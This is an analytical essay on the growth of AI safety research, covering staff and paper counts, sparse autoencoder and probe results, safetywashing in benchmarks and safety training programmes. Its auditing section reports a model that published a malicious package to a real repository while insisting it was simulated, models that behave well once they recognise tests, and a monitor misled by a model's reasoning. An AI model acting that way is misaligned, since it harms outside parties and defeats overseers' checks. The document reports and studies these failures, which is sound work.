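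The 26% may be too high, because McAleese's list of organisations was longer in 2025 than in 2022. The organisations on the newer list that already existed in 2022 total 386 FTEs at the sizes he gives. If the field had 386 FTEs that year, it grew by 16% a year. Some of those organisations have presumably grown since, so the true rate for the organisations on his list is probably between 16% and 26%.

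Even 26% annual growth would not be unusual for machine learning. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, which is also growth of about 26% a year. One of the five conferences did not meet in 2014, so this slightly overstates the growth. The number of papers may grow at a different rate from the number of researchers, but the comparison gives little reason to think that specialist safety staff were becoming a larger part of the field.

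Organisations that opened in 2023 or later account for much of the increase. They have 243 of the 604 FTEs in McAleese's detailed count, or 40%. They include all three organisations he classes as working on evaluation: the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. Only eight FTEs remain in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions.

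Government institutes are still small by these estimates. McAleese estimates that the UK institute has another 25 people in governance, the European AI Office has 50 people and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has 10. He classes the European and American staff as non-technical, so in his data the UK institute has nearly all of the technical staff that governments could call on at short notice.

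### People missing from the count

McAleese's method works best for organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. It probably doesn't count an academic who spends half her time improving language models and half studying how they deceive people. McAleese estimated that the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group, had 10 FTEs. A researcher there said the real figure was about 18 and that many academics do safety work without calling it that.

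The large companies are also difficult to count. McAleese lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, based partly on their research agendas and publications. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese acknowledged that he could be missing many staff who work on safety some of the time. At a single company, 200 engineers each spending a quarter of their time on safety would add 50 FTEs, more than he lists for any company.

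His technical list includes only one research group in China, at Peking University. ETO's *AI safety*, a page of statistics from a data project that draws on CSET's analysts, ranks Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences second and third in the world by number of safety articles from 2019 to 2024. The number of articles with Chinese authors grew by 365% over that period, compared with 66% for American authors. These figures cover only articles in English and use a very broad definition of safety, but the Chinese researchers who wrote those articles would matter in an international crisis.

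The estimate also overcounts somewhat, since not everyone at a safety organisation does safety research. Another reader noticed that McAleese had always revised his figures for past years upward, and suggested that he was still missing enough people to raise the total by 50% to 100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs in 2025. McAleese thought he had revised the figures partly because he had added organisations and partly because he had changed his assumption about their early size. The higher figures are plausible, but nobody has checked them against a census.

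### Counting papers

Published research grew much faster than McAleese's staff numbers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, covers every paper that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as mainly about safety, reliability, ethics or general capabilities. The analysis defined safety fairly narrowly, as work on advanced systems and misalignment.

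| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of accepted papers grew by a factor of about 2.5, and the number of safety papers by a factor of 15.5. If McAleese's specialists had written all the safety papers, their output would have risen from 0.16 papers per FTE to 1.24. Some of them may have switched from writing blog posts to writing conference papers, but an eightfold rise is hard to believe. It is much more likely that other people wrote most of the new papers.

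The same analysis supports this. It searched the papers for links to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found such a link for 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text it could retrieve, or 16%, compared with roughly a third for earlier years combined. By its own estimate, the search missed about 10% of affiliations, far too few to explain the drop.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found a similar rise at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. It counted 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, while the total number of papers nearly tripled over the whole period. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both studies used models from the DeepSeek family, very similar categories and many of the same papers. However, Silva and Oduro checked their results with a model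 from a different company, which agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as ethics or safety.

The growth was also uneven. Silva and Oduro's percentages imply that papers on interpretability and related attempts to understand models rose from about 19 in 2020 to about 417 in 2025, while papers on agent foundations rose from about six to about eight. At least at these conferences, the boom seems to have brought hardly any new people to agent foundations, which is roughly the work most distant from ordinary machine learning.

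Evaluation is harder to measure, and neither study gives a good count of the work done since 2022. Silva and Oduro found 91 papers on harm and trustworthiness tests and 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities over the whole six years. They left out the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many researchers would submit a new test. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 55 papers on dangerous-capability tests at its three conferences, up from almost none in the early years. It left out workshop papers, preprints and company reports, which make up a large part of safety research.

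### How the definition changes the numbers

Keyword searches give yet another result. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability", the name for attempts to work out the algorithms inside a trained network. The search returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. A search for "explainable artificial intelligence", an older and broader term, returned 934, 1,274 and 1,963 for the same years. Publications matching the newer term grew nearly eightfold while those matching the older one only doubled, but neither count is a good measure of how many people can study the inside of a model.

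Many early papers on mechanistic interpretability appeared on blogs that the database does not cover, and other researchers do the same kind of work without using the phrase. Many people now also apply the label to probing, which means training a simple classifier on a network's internal activity to see what information is there. Language researchers used probing long before mechanistic interpretability had a name, and some of them complained that the newcomers were rediscovering their methods. A count based on the label would treat some of those language researchers as new arrivals.

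ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* defines safety broadly enough to include robustness, explainability and unwanted bias. It estimates about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, with annual output up 312%. By this definition, safety already had tens of thousands of papers before the recent boom. Safety still made up only about 2% of AI research, the same share as in ETO's previous edition, because AI research as a whole was growing so quickly.

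Researchers counting much the same thing can also disagree widely. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, selected papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model filter the results. Silva and Oduro ran their own classifier on 1,882 papers that this method had labelled safety. It classed only 27% as safety, with 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and the rest as ethics. Silva and Oduro had deliberately excluded robustness and verification, which Roytburg and Miller counted as safety.

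This makes it hard to tell a pivot from a change of label. Suppose a researcher has spent years finding small changes to photographs that fool an image classifier. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, that is reliability research. She then starts looking for small changes to a prompt that get past a chatbot's refusals, which counts as safety research under the same rules. She would be counted as new to safety research, although she is asking nearly the same question about a different model. Movva and colleagues found that researchers who moved to language models often kept their old questions, so there are probably many people like her.

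Adversarial robustness and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) together make up about a quarter of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Some researchers in these areas will have changed their questions as well as their models, so a quarter overstates this kind of relabelling. Other kinds would add to the total. For example, a team that has always trained chatbots to follow instructions can honestly describe its next paper as alignment.

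People who know how to attack a chatbot could help in a crisis even if they only relabelled their existing work as safety research. But their move into safety isn't evidence that researchers can learn a new way of framing problems in a few months, because they may not have needed to.

### Where the newcomers came from

The publication figures don't separate established researchers who moved into safety from other subjects from new graduates. In the LessWrong analysis, the training programme MATS hosted more of the conference papers than any other organisation, which suggests that people early in their careers contributed, but it hosted only 48 of the 2,328 papers. Safety might have drawn the same mixture of established researchers and beginners as language-model research did in 2023, though nobody has shown that it did.

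*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) follows AI researchers from year to year and distinguishes those who migrated into a subfield from those whose first recorded work was in it. Applying this method to safety would give a better answer, but someone would also have to read a sample of each migrant's earlier papers. Otherwise, they would wrongly count the woman who moved from photographs to chatbots as a migrant.

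Many of the newcomers may not have stayed. Roytburg and Miller found that 20,690 people wrote safety and ethics papers from 2020 to 2025, but only 4,564, or 22%, wrote more than one. Some had started too recently to publish again, and the data did not yet include the 2025 papers from ICML and NeurIPS. Still, a field could have thousands of authors but far fewer people who have worked on its problems long enough to supervise others.

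One professor who worked on alignment before it became popular recalls that few AI researchers had been interested in the subject out of curiosity. By his account, interest surged from 2020 because language models such as GPT-3 had abilities that took specialised skill to bring out, and alignment methods made the models more useful. For a while, students wanted to work on alignment while their professors told them it was a waste of time. The usual view then became that alignment was obviously a problem but did not threaten human existence. Most of the researchers who joined at this stage did not seriously engage with the original concern that it might.

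He also remembers that in 2021 and 2022 more established researchers began to approach him with serious worries about extinction and ask what they should do. His account therefore describes an earlier group that came because alignment was useful and a later group that was frightened. He bases it on his own conversations and gives no numbers for either group.

Survey evidence fits the first part of his account. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports on a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Only 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Most were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources or protection from shutdown. The survey covered AI experts generally, so people who had moved into safety may have known more.

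Silva and Oduro's figures are also consistent with this. Of the 2,182 safety papers in their data, only 14 were mainly about scheming and deception by AI systems, and only two were mainly about control, which means safeguards intended to work even if a model is trying to defeat them. The figures understate the amount of this work because specialists publish much of it outside conferences, but they suggest that the wider machine learning community mostly chose other subjects.

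### The case that academics were already contributing

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, argues that the dedicated safety community overlooks how much others were already doing. That community is small even compared with a single academic subfield. Some research on making AI more capable also makes current systems safer, and some research on current systems will help with more powerful ones. The essay concludes that academics in neighbouring areas contribute at least as much as the dedicated community, to within roughly a factor of ten. Its author is confident that the contribution is notable, but not in the specific estimates.

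*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed the academic safety literature and found that a significant part of it concerned safe reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to stop an agent from doing damage while it learns by trial and error. The number of publications had been growing since 2016, well before the boom in language models.

How much this work adds depends almost entirely on how relevant it is to alignment. If 10,000 academics work in neighbouring areas and each contributes 3% as much to alignment as a specialist would, together they contribute as much as the 300 specialists McAleese counted in 2022. At 0.3%, they contribute as much as 30. Commenters on the essay mostly accepted that the different kinds of research overlap but disagreed about how much. One said he would much rather have the dedicated community's work from the last decade than the work done outside it.

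The professor's account and this essay are compatible. A researcher can build a good method for detecting faults without worrying about extinction, and people can judge the method on its merits, whatever the researcher's reasons for joining. But someone who joined for other reasons might be less likely to ask whether the method would still work on a system that was trying to hide the fault.

### Why a surge could be different

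Ordinary growth is much slower than the surge in the earlier example, in which 3,000 newcomers joined 600 specialists in half a year. At 26% a year, a field of 600 adds about 75 people in six months and takes nearly eight years to reach 3,600. Organisations that have coped with ordinary growth might not cope with the surge. They may also have limited that growth, since a safety team can only hire as many people as it can pay and supervise. We can't infer from staff growth how many others applied or would have come if asked.

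Much of the growth in McAleese's count also came from new organisations, which take time to set up. The 30 that opened from 2023 onwards averaged about eight FTEs each in 2025. In a crisis lasting months, most newcomers would have to join existing teams or form new ones inside companies and universities that already have computers and payrolls.

People who joined in a crisis would also differ from those who joined in ordinary years, who could choose when to move and find a problem that suited them. If the most interested researchers have already moved, later recruits may be less willing to learn an unfamiliar way of thinking. But people who join out of fear may take deception and loss of control more seriously than people who joined because alignment improved a product. We can't tell from the record since 2022 which effect would be larger.

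Introductions that alignment researchers write for newcomers would probably work best as papers. The forum post *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* points out that academics mostly read papers, so they may never see important ideas that appear only on forums.

The sharpest rise in these figures came between 2023 and 2024, when safety papers at the three conferences increased from 101 to 370. This followed ChatGPT's release and the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Many people can evidently start publishing on safety within a year or two when they have capable models to experiment on and conferences that accept such work. But language models were also becoming the main subject of machine learning then, so many of these researchers could work on safety without leaving their own field.

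## What the growth in interpretability and evaluation work produced

Many of the people who took up safety research after 2022 went into interpretability and evaluation, and some of their work is now old enough to judge. It offers a partial test of the worry that a surge of new researchers would work on the wrong problems. Newcomers and veterans often worked on the same papers, so their mistakes are hard to separate. But we can still see how capable researchers decided what to measure, and how long they took to notice when they had measured the wrong thing.

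### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Interpretability researchers want to know what information an activation contains. They usually can't find out by looking at one number at a time, because a single neuron (the unit that produces one number) often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers think a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, and that a model can have more directions than neurons.

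A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate and much simpler network that researchers train to find such directions. They use it roughly as follows:

1. They run a great deal of text through the language model and record the activations at one layer.
2. The autoencoder turns each activation, x, into a much longer list of strengths, f, with one entry for each feature it has learned. Most of the entries are zero.
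3. It multiplies each feature's direction by that feature's strength and adds up the results. This gives x̂, an attempted copy of the original activation.
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make good copies from few features.
5. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "legal language".

In a common version, training minimises this quantity:

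loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared term grows as the copy gets worse. The sum grows as the autoencoder uses more features or uses them more strongly, and λ sets the weight of the sum.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the autoencoder has learned three feature directions: (1, 0) for French text, (0, 1) for legal text and (0.6, 0.8) for poetry. It can copy the activation (1.2, 1.6) perfectly either by combining French at strength 1.2 with legal text at strength 1.6, for a penalty of 2.8λ, or by using poetry alone at strength 2, for a penalty of 2λ. Training favours poetry because its penalty is smaller, even if the text was a French contract. Researchers can't simply check for this error in a real model, because nobody has a list of its true features.

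### A test on harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Its two main goals, according to a company progress update, were to scale them to larger models and to study their basic properties. Researchers usually compared SAEs by how accurately they copied activations with a given number of features. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that few studies had rigorously compared SAEs with standard methods, and that without improvement on a useful task it isn't clear whether anyone is making progress.

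Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the Google DeepMind team reported such a comparison in 2025. The task was to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including those disguised with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past the model's refusals. The researchers also included prompts that contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count.

The team compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and classifies the request as harmful if the total exceeds a threshold. They expected the autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

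They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and included jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen. The linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit its training data. One using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

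The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copies of the activations. It did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the originals, which suggests the autoencoder had discarded information needed for the task. Smith and colleagues could not say why. The model might have no single concept of harmful intent, for instance, or the autoencoder might have failed to learn one.

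The autoencoders did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in trivial ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and the team corrected this before comparing the methods. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could spot such patterns about as well.

One task isn't enough to show whether a method is useful, and the team said its own result alone would not have changed its direction. But other groups had by then reported similarly disappointing results from using autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. The team gave autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. The result was less discouraging for interpretability as a whole, since a linear probe also reads a model's internal activity.

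### The researchers whom newcomers overlooked

Linear probes came from an older group of language researchers. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how two communities came to study the insides of language models separately. The language researchers had begun this work by 2016 and held a dedicated workshop in 2018. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models, to distinguish it from methods that highlight which pixels affected a decision. His group turned to language models in 2021, and a new community formed around its work.

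Many members of that community came from outside language research, or outside machine learning altogether, because they feared AI might threaten human existence. In this case, the people motivated by safety had less experience than the mainstream researchers.

The two groups framed similar work differently. Language researchers had often asked where a model represented grammar or other features of language. The newcomers wanted to work out the model's computations, as a programmer might recover readable code from a compiled program. One of their best-known results explains how a model can continue "ABABA" with "B". Some components locate an earlier "A", and others identify what came after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe say this result went beyond earlier work, which had mostly described such components one at a time, and that it excited the language researchers too.

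But the newcomers also repeated old mistakes. By 2019, language researchers had found that some probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Random representations contain nothing a model has learned, so those probes could not have been measuring the model's knowledge. Researchers responded with stricter comparisons and simpler probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe pointed out in 2024 that autoencoders were open to many of the same criticisms, including a lack of evidence that the features they find cause the model's behaviour.

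According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, when the newcomers were criticized for rediscovering old methods, they replied that their detailed explanations gave a deeper understanding of how models behave. Both sides had reason to be unaware of each other. Until mid-2023, the newcomers mostly shared results on forums, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, and some opposed any publication because they thought it would help people build more dangerous systems.

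Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older community, so they may be inclined to stress what it did first, but they still credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. Their account suggests that mainstream researchers can judge very well whether a method works, even if they haven't thought much about catastrophic risk. Those researchers were less likely to apply that judgement to deception or harmful intent until other people made those questions prominent. A surge that brought the two groups together early might avoid some of the wasted work.

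### The turn to practical goals

The Google DeepMind team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). It admitted to "significant tactical errors" in its autoencoder research and said progress would have been much faster if the team had measured it with practical tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

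The researchers seem mainly to have framed the problem badly. They were technically strong and had a metric they could improve, but they didn't know what improving it would allow them to do. Machine learning researchers routinely compare a new method with a simple one on a useful task, so a newcomer might well have suggested it. Specialists corrected the mistake themselves, though, with help from early-career researchers. MATS, the training programme, lists the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, including Nanda, among its fellows' research.

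The team now starts with something that would help make advanced AI safe, then looks for a task on existing models that would show progress towards it. It tries the simplest methods first and aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising.

Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing the model, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers subtracted the activation produced by a prompt indicating a real user from the one produced by a prompt indicating a test, and used the difference as a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction from the model's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Features from autoencoders did no better than this method, which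 takes far fewer resources.

Autoencoders remain useful when researchers don't know what to look for. For example, researchers studying why models invent facts came across features that seemed to indicate whether a model had any information about a person or thing. Strengthening or weakening those features could make the model invent an answer or say it didn't know. Nanda says autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses but perform worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

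Jack Lindsey, who led the Sonnet 4.5 work, prefers to start by exploring a model's odd behaviour freely and to use an objective task as a final check. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, and took a month or two to produce anything definite. Google DeepMind thinks his approach succeeds partly because his team has excellent research taste and early access to new models. Most researchers who moved into alignment in a crisis would have neither, so they would probably do better starting with a clear task.

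A clear task can also mislead people. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly state their intention to lie. It could score perfectly on a test of such cases and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. Somebody has to ask how the task differs from the real problem, much as Daniel did about Ruth's detector.

Interpretability's original goal of understanding a model almost completely may be out of reach, however the problem is framed. Concepts can be spread across several layers, for instance, and when researchers disable one component, others may compensate and hide its effect. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google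 DeepMind and several universities, and Smith and colleagues refer readers to it for further problems with autoencoders. Newcomers can hardly be blamed for not solving problems that so many specialists have yet to solve.

### Safety tests that measured capability

Evaluation researchers also struggled to choose the right thing to measure. A test meant to measure safety may mostly measure capability. If so, a developer can raise the safety score just by training a larger model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to check for this.

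They collected the scores of 26 chatbot models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most from model to model. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score:

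capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's adjusted scores on the 12 tests, and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights.

They then arranged each safety test so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated how closely the models' ranking on that test matched their ranking by capability. The measure they used, Spearman's correlation, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank the same on both measures except that the top two change places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90%. A result of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

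These are some of the main results for chatbot models in 2024:

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
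| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups equally | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely tracked capability. They suggested that people still called this safety research because companies wanted to look responsible, applicants wanted grants, and work by well-known safety researchers tended to count as safety research whatever it contained.

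How researchers score a test can matter as much as what it tests. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Across models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and always says it is 95% sure is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model that is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. But their Brier scores are about 0.05 and 0.24, where lower is better. The more accurate model scores about five times better on a measure that many people would take to be about how honestly a model reports its uncertainty.

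A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models might really be safer in some respects, and a researcher can still use the test to compare two training methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this but think people soon ignore rules about proper use. Their sample also ranged from very small models to fairly large ones, which makes it easier for differences in capability to dominate the scores. Among a few leading models of similar ability, the safety and capability rankings might match less closely.

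Like mainstream researchers, specialists in scalable oversight chose tests that tracked capability. They study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and they used GPQA and QuALITY in their experiments. Ren and colleagues note that scalable oversight was popular with safety-minded researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but had attracted little interest elsewhere. The choice of tests was reasonable because the specialists needed hard questions with known answers, but a higher score would show better supervision only if they had held the model constant.

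Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to safety research. Their evidence doesn't support this well, because alignment theorists have long worried about AI systems that seek power or tell people what they want to hear, and scores on tests for those tendencies did not simply rise with capability. The results better support checking a measure before relying on it, whoever proposed it. A mainstream researcher with a good grasp of statistics could do such checks almost immediately.

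Developers have since made more use of tests of how models behave in simulated situations. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to create such situations for other models. In March 2026, it released AuditBench, a set of 56 models in which researchers had implanted hidden behaviours. Researchers can test auditing methods on these models, much as OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to do with deliberately misaligned models, and the same limitation applies.

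### What Anthropic's auditing missed

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release auditing could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. By September, it had published an assessment of incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, and had to explain why the same kind of auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe.

The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. In the exercise, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake left it connected. It published a malicious software package in a real public repository while repeatedly stating in its written reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic at first took this as evidence that the model believed it was in a simulation, but later decided that the model had been reasoning in a biased way and acting recklessly.

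Experiments on the model's records supported the new view. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to be probably real. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed parts of the record with a reminder to stay within the exercise. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

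Interpretability contributed less. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, a newer tool that describes an activation in a paragraph of ordinary English. Researchers don't have to label thousands of separate features to use it, but its descriptions can contain fabricated details. Anthropic compared the descriptions with the output of a second tool, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. Together, the two tools provided weak evidence that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state supported. Anthropic still put most trust in reading the model's reasoning and asking it questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting the answers.

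The failure occurred partly because Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules. Once it built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is the later version of Mythos 5, so the test evidently does not just measure how advanced a model is.

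An outsider with experience of security exercises might have suggested the missing case, since such exercises sometimes have faulty set-ups. But the new test shows why evaluation remains difficult. The models correctly thought they were in a simulation, and they took severely harmful actions only when they had described the situation as at least partly fake. Anthropic doesn't know how often they would do the same in real situations, or how often real users would create similar conditions.

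A training decision at Anthropic shows another way that evaluation can fail. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, but only one practised on tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The version trained without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between previous training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the tasks was a mistake.

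The researchers had therefore thought of a relevant safeguard and had some evidence in its favour, but the tests weren't precise enough to be conclusive. Extra staff could have helped by improving the training tasks and repeating the comparisons. But they might not have changed how the company acted on an uncertain result, because it was also weighing safety against usability.

This is Anthropic's account of its own failures, and Anthropic relied heavily on AI systems to classify the records. METR has agreed to investigate independently. The admission is still fairly strong evidence about auditing, because Anthropic had little to gain from saying its tests had missed something serious.

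### Tools in everyday use

People who work on interpretability and evaluation can reasonably reply that, despite these failures, they have also done a good deal of useful work. In the interview published by 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he had become a convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective. Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activity the model has already produced, and Smith and colleagues expect them to be useful for monitoring the most advanced models.

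Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks are an example of routine use. The company ships its models with classifiers that look for dangerous cyber activity and can end a session. When it ran the classifiers on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth, each one flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in every incident, and a single flag would have been enough to stop the model. They were off during the exercises because they flag so much legitimate security work. Anthropic estimates that they would have blocked all three attacks in ordinary use.

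Another safeguard, which checks each action an agent proposes, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of those of Claude Opus 4.7, the model in one of the other incidents. It would have denied only 7% of an internal research model's actions, perhaps because that model's attack closely resembled an ordinary exercise. Newcomers with a background in machine learning or security could probably improve this kind of tool within months, because they would have real failures to study and could measure the result.

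Researchers moving into alignment would also need to know that a misaligned model can influence the system monitoring it. In an Anthropic test, a separate monitor that reviews records after the event flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It had treated the model's claims that everything was simulated as true. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and the surrounding messages, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

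That fault was easy to find once somebody looked for it, and a newcomer who had heard of it could check other monitors for the same weakness. It is much harder to know how many situations nobody has thought to test. Anthropic says that designing alignment tests that reliably predict a model's behaviour after release is an open research problem, and expects it to become harder as models get better at recognising tests. Its specialists have worked on this for years with full access to the models, so inexperience doesn't explain their failure to solve it. Newcomers could test many more situations than the specialists have time for, but they would also struggle to decide when they had tested enough.

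## How long switching takes: training programmes, grants and individual researchers

Several organisations already train newcomers to do safety research, so we have some idea of how long the switch takes. People who get into the best-known programmes often have a first paper within six months to a year. The programmes publish much less about how long newcomers need before they can choose good research questions on their own.

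### Three training programmes

MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that summer's cohort was the programme's largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows work full time on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks and meet a mentor for at least an hour a week. Those who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts got one. MATS does not require experience in AI safety.

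About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places that summer, according to an unsigned analysis of selection at MATS (2026), apparently written for the programme itself.

ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches technical skills. Participants build a language model from scratch, study its internal workings, train agents with reinforcement learning and write evaluations. Only the last week is left for their own projects. The summer 2026 course received 571 applications. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished. Twelve of these held or were working towards a doctorate, and the group included people from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Eight were already doing safety work or had come from safety fellowships.

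Anthropic's Fellows Program began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people and now lasts four months. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* says applicants need strong Python skills but no doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, the programme started in December 2024, and more than 80% of the first cohort produced research papers, though that cohort had at most 15 people.

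Many people who finish these programmes stay in the field. MATS has 527 alumni and reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. Anthropic says over 35% of its past fellows joined the company to work on safety full time. In one job posting it says over 40% received an offer, and in another it gives a range of 25 to 50% for earlier cohorts.

Six of the 26 people who finished the ARENA course in 2026 had full-time safety jobs lined up, but all six had secured them before it began. Another six were being considered for jobs, two of them as a direct result of attending.

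### From a first paper to leading research

A survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025 gives a rough idea of how long publication takes. The percentages that MATS alumni reported imply these numbers:

| Cohort | Respondents | Had published since MATS | Had a paper at a top conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 12 | 6 |
| Earlier cohorts | 73 | 56 | 29 |

The 2025 fellows had only just finished when they answered, and about a third had already published something, compared with about three-quarters of earlier fellows. Some of the difference comes from the time conferences take to review papers. Alumni also chose whether to respond, and those with papers may have been more likely to respond.

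OpenAI seems to expect newcomers to work at a similar speed. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that OpenAI's new fellowship runs for a little under five months, from September 2026 to February 2027, and that fellows should produce a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end.

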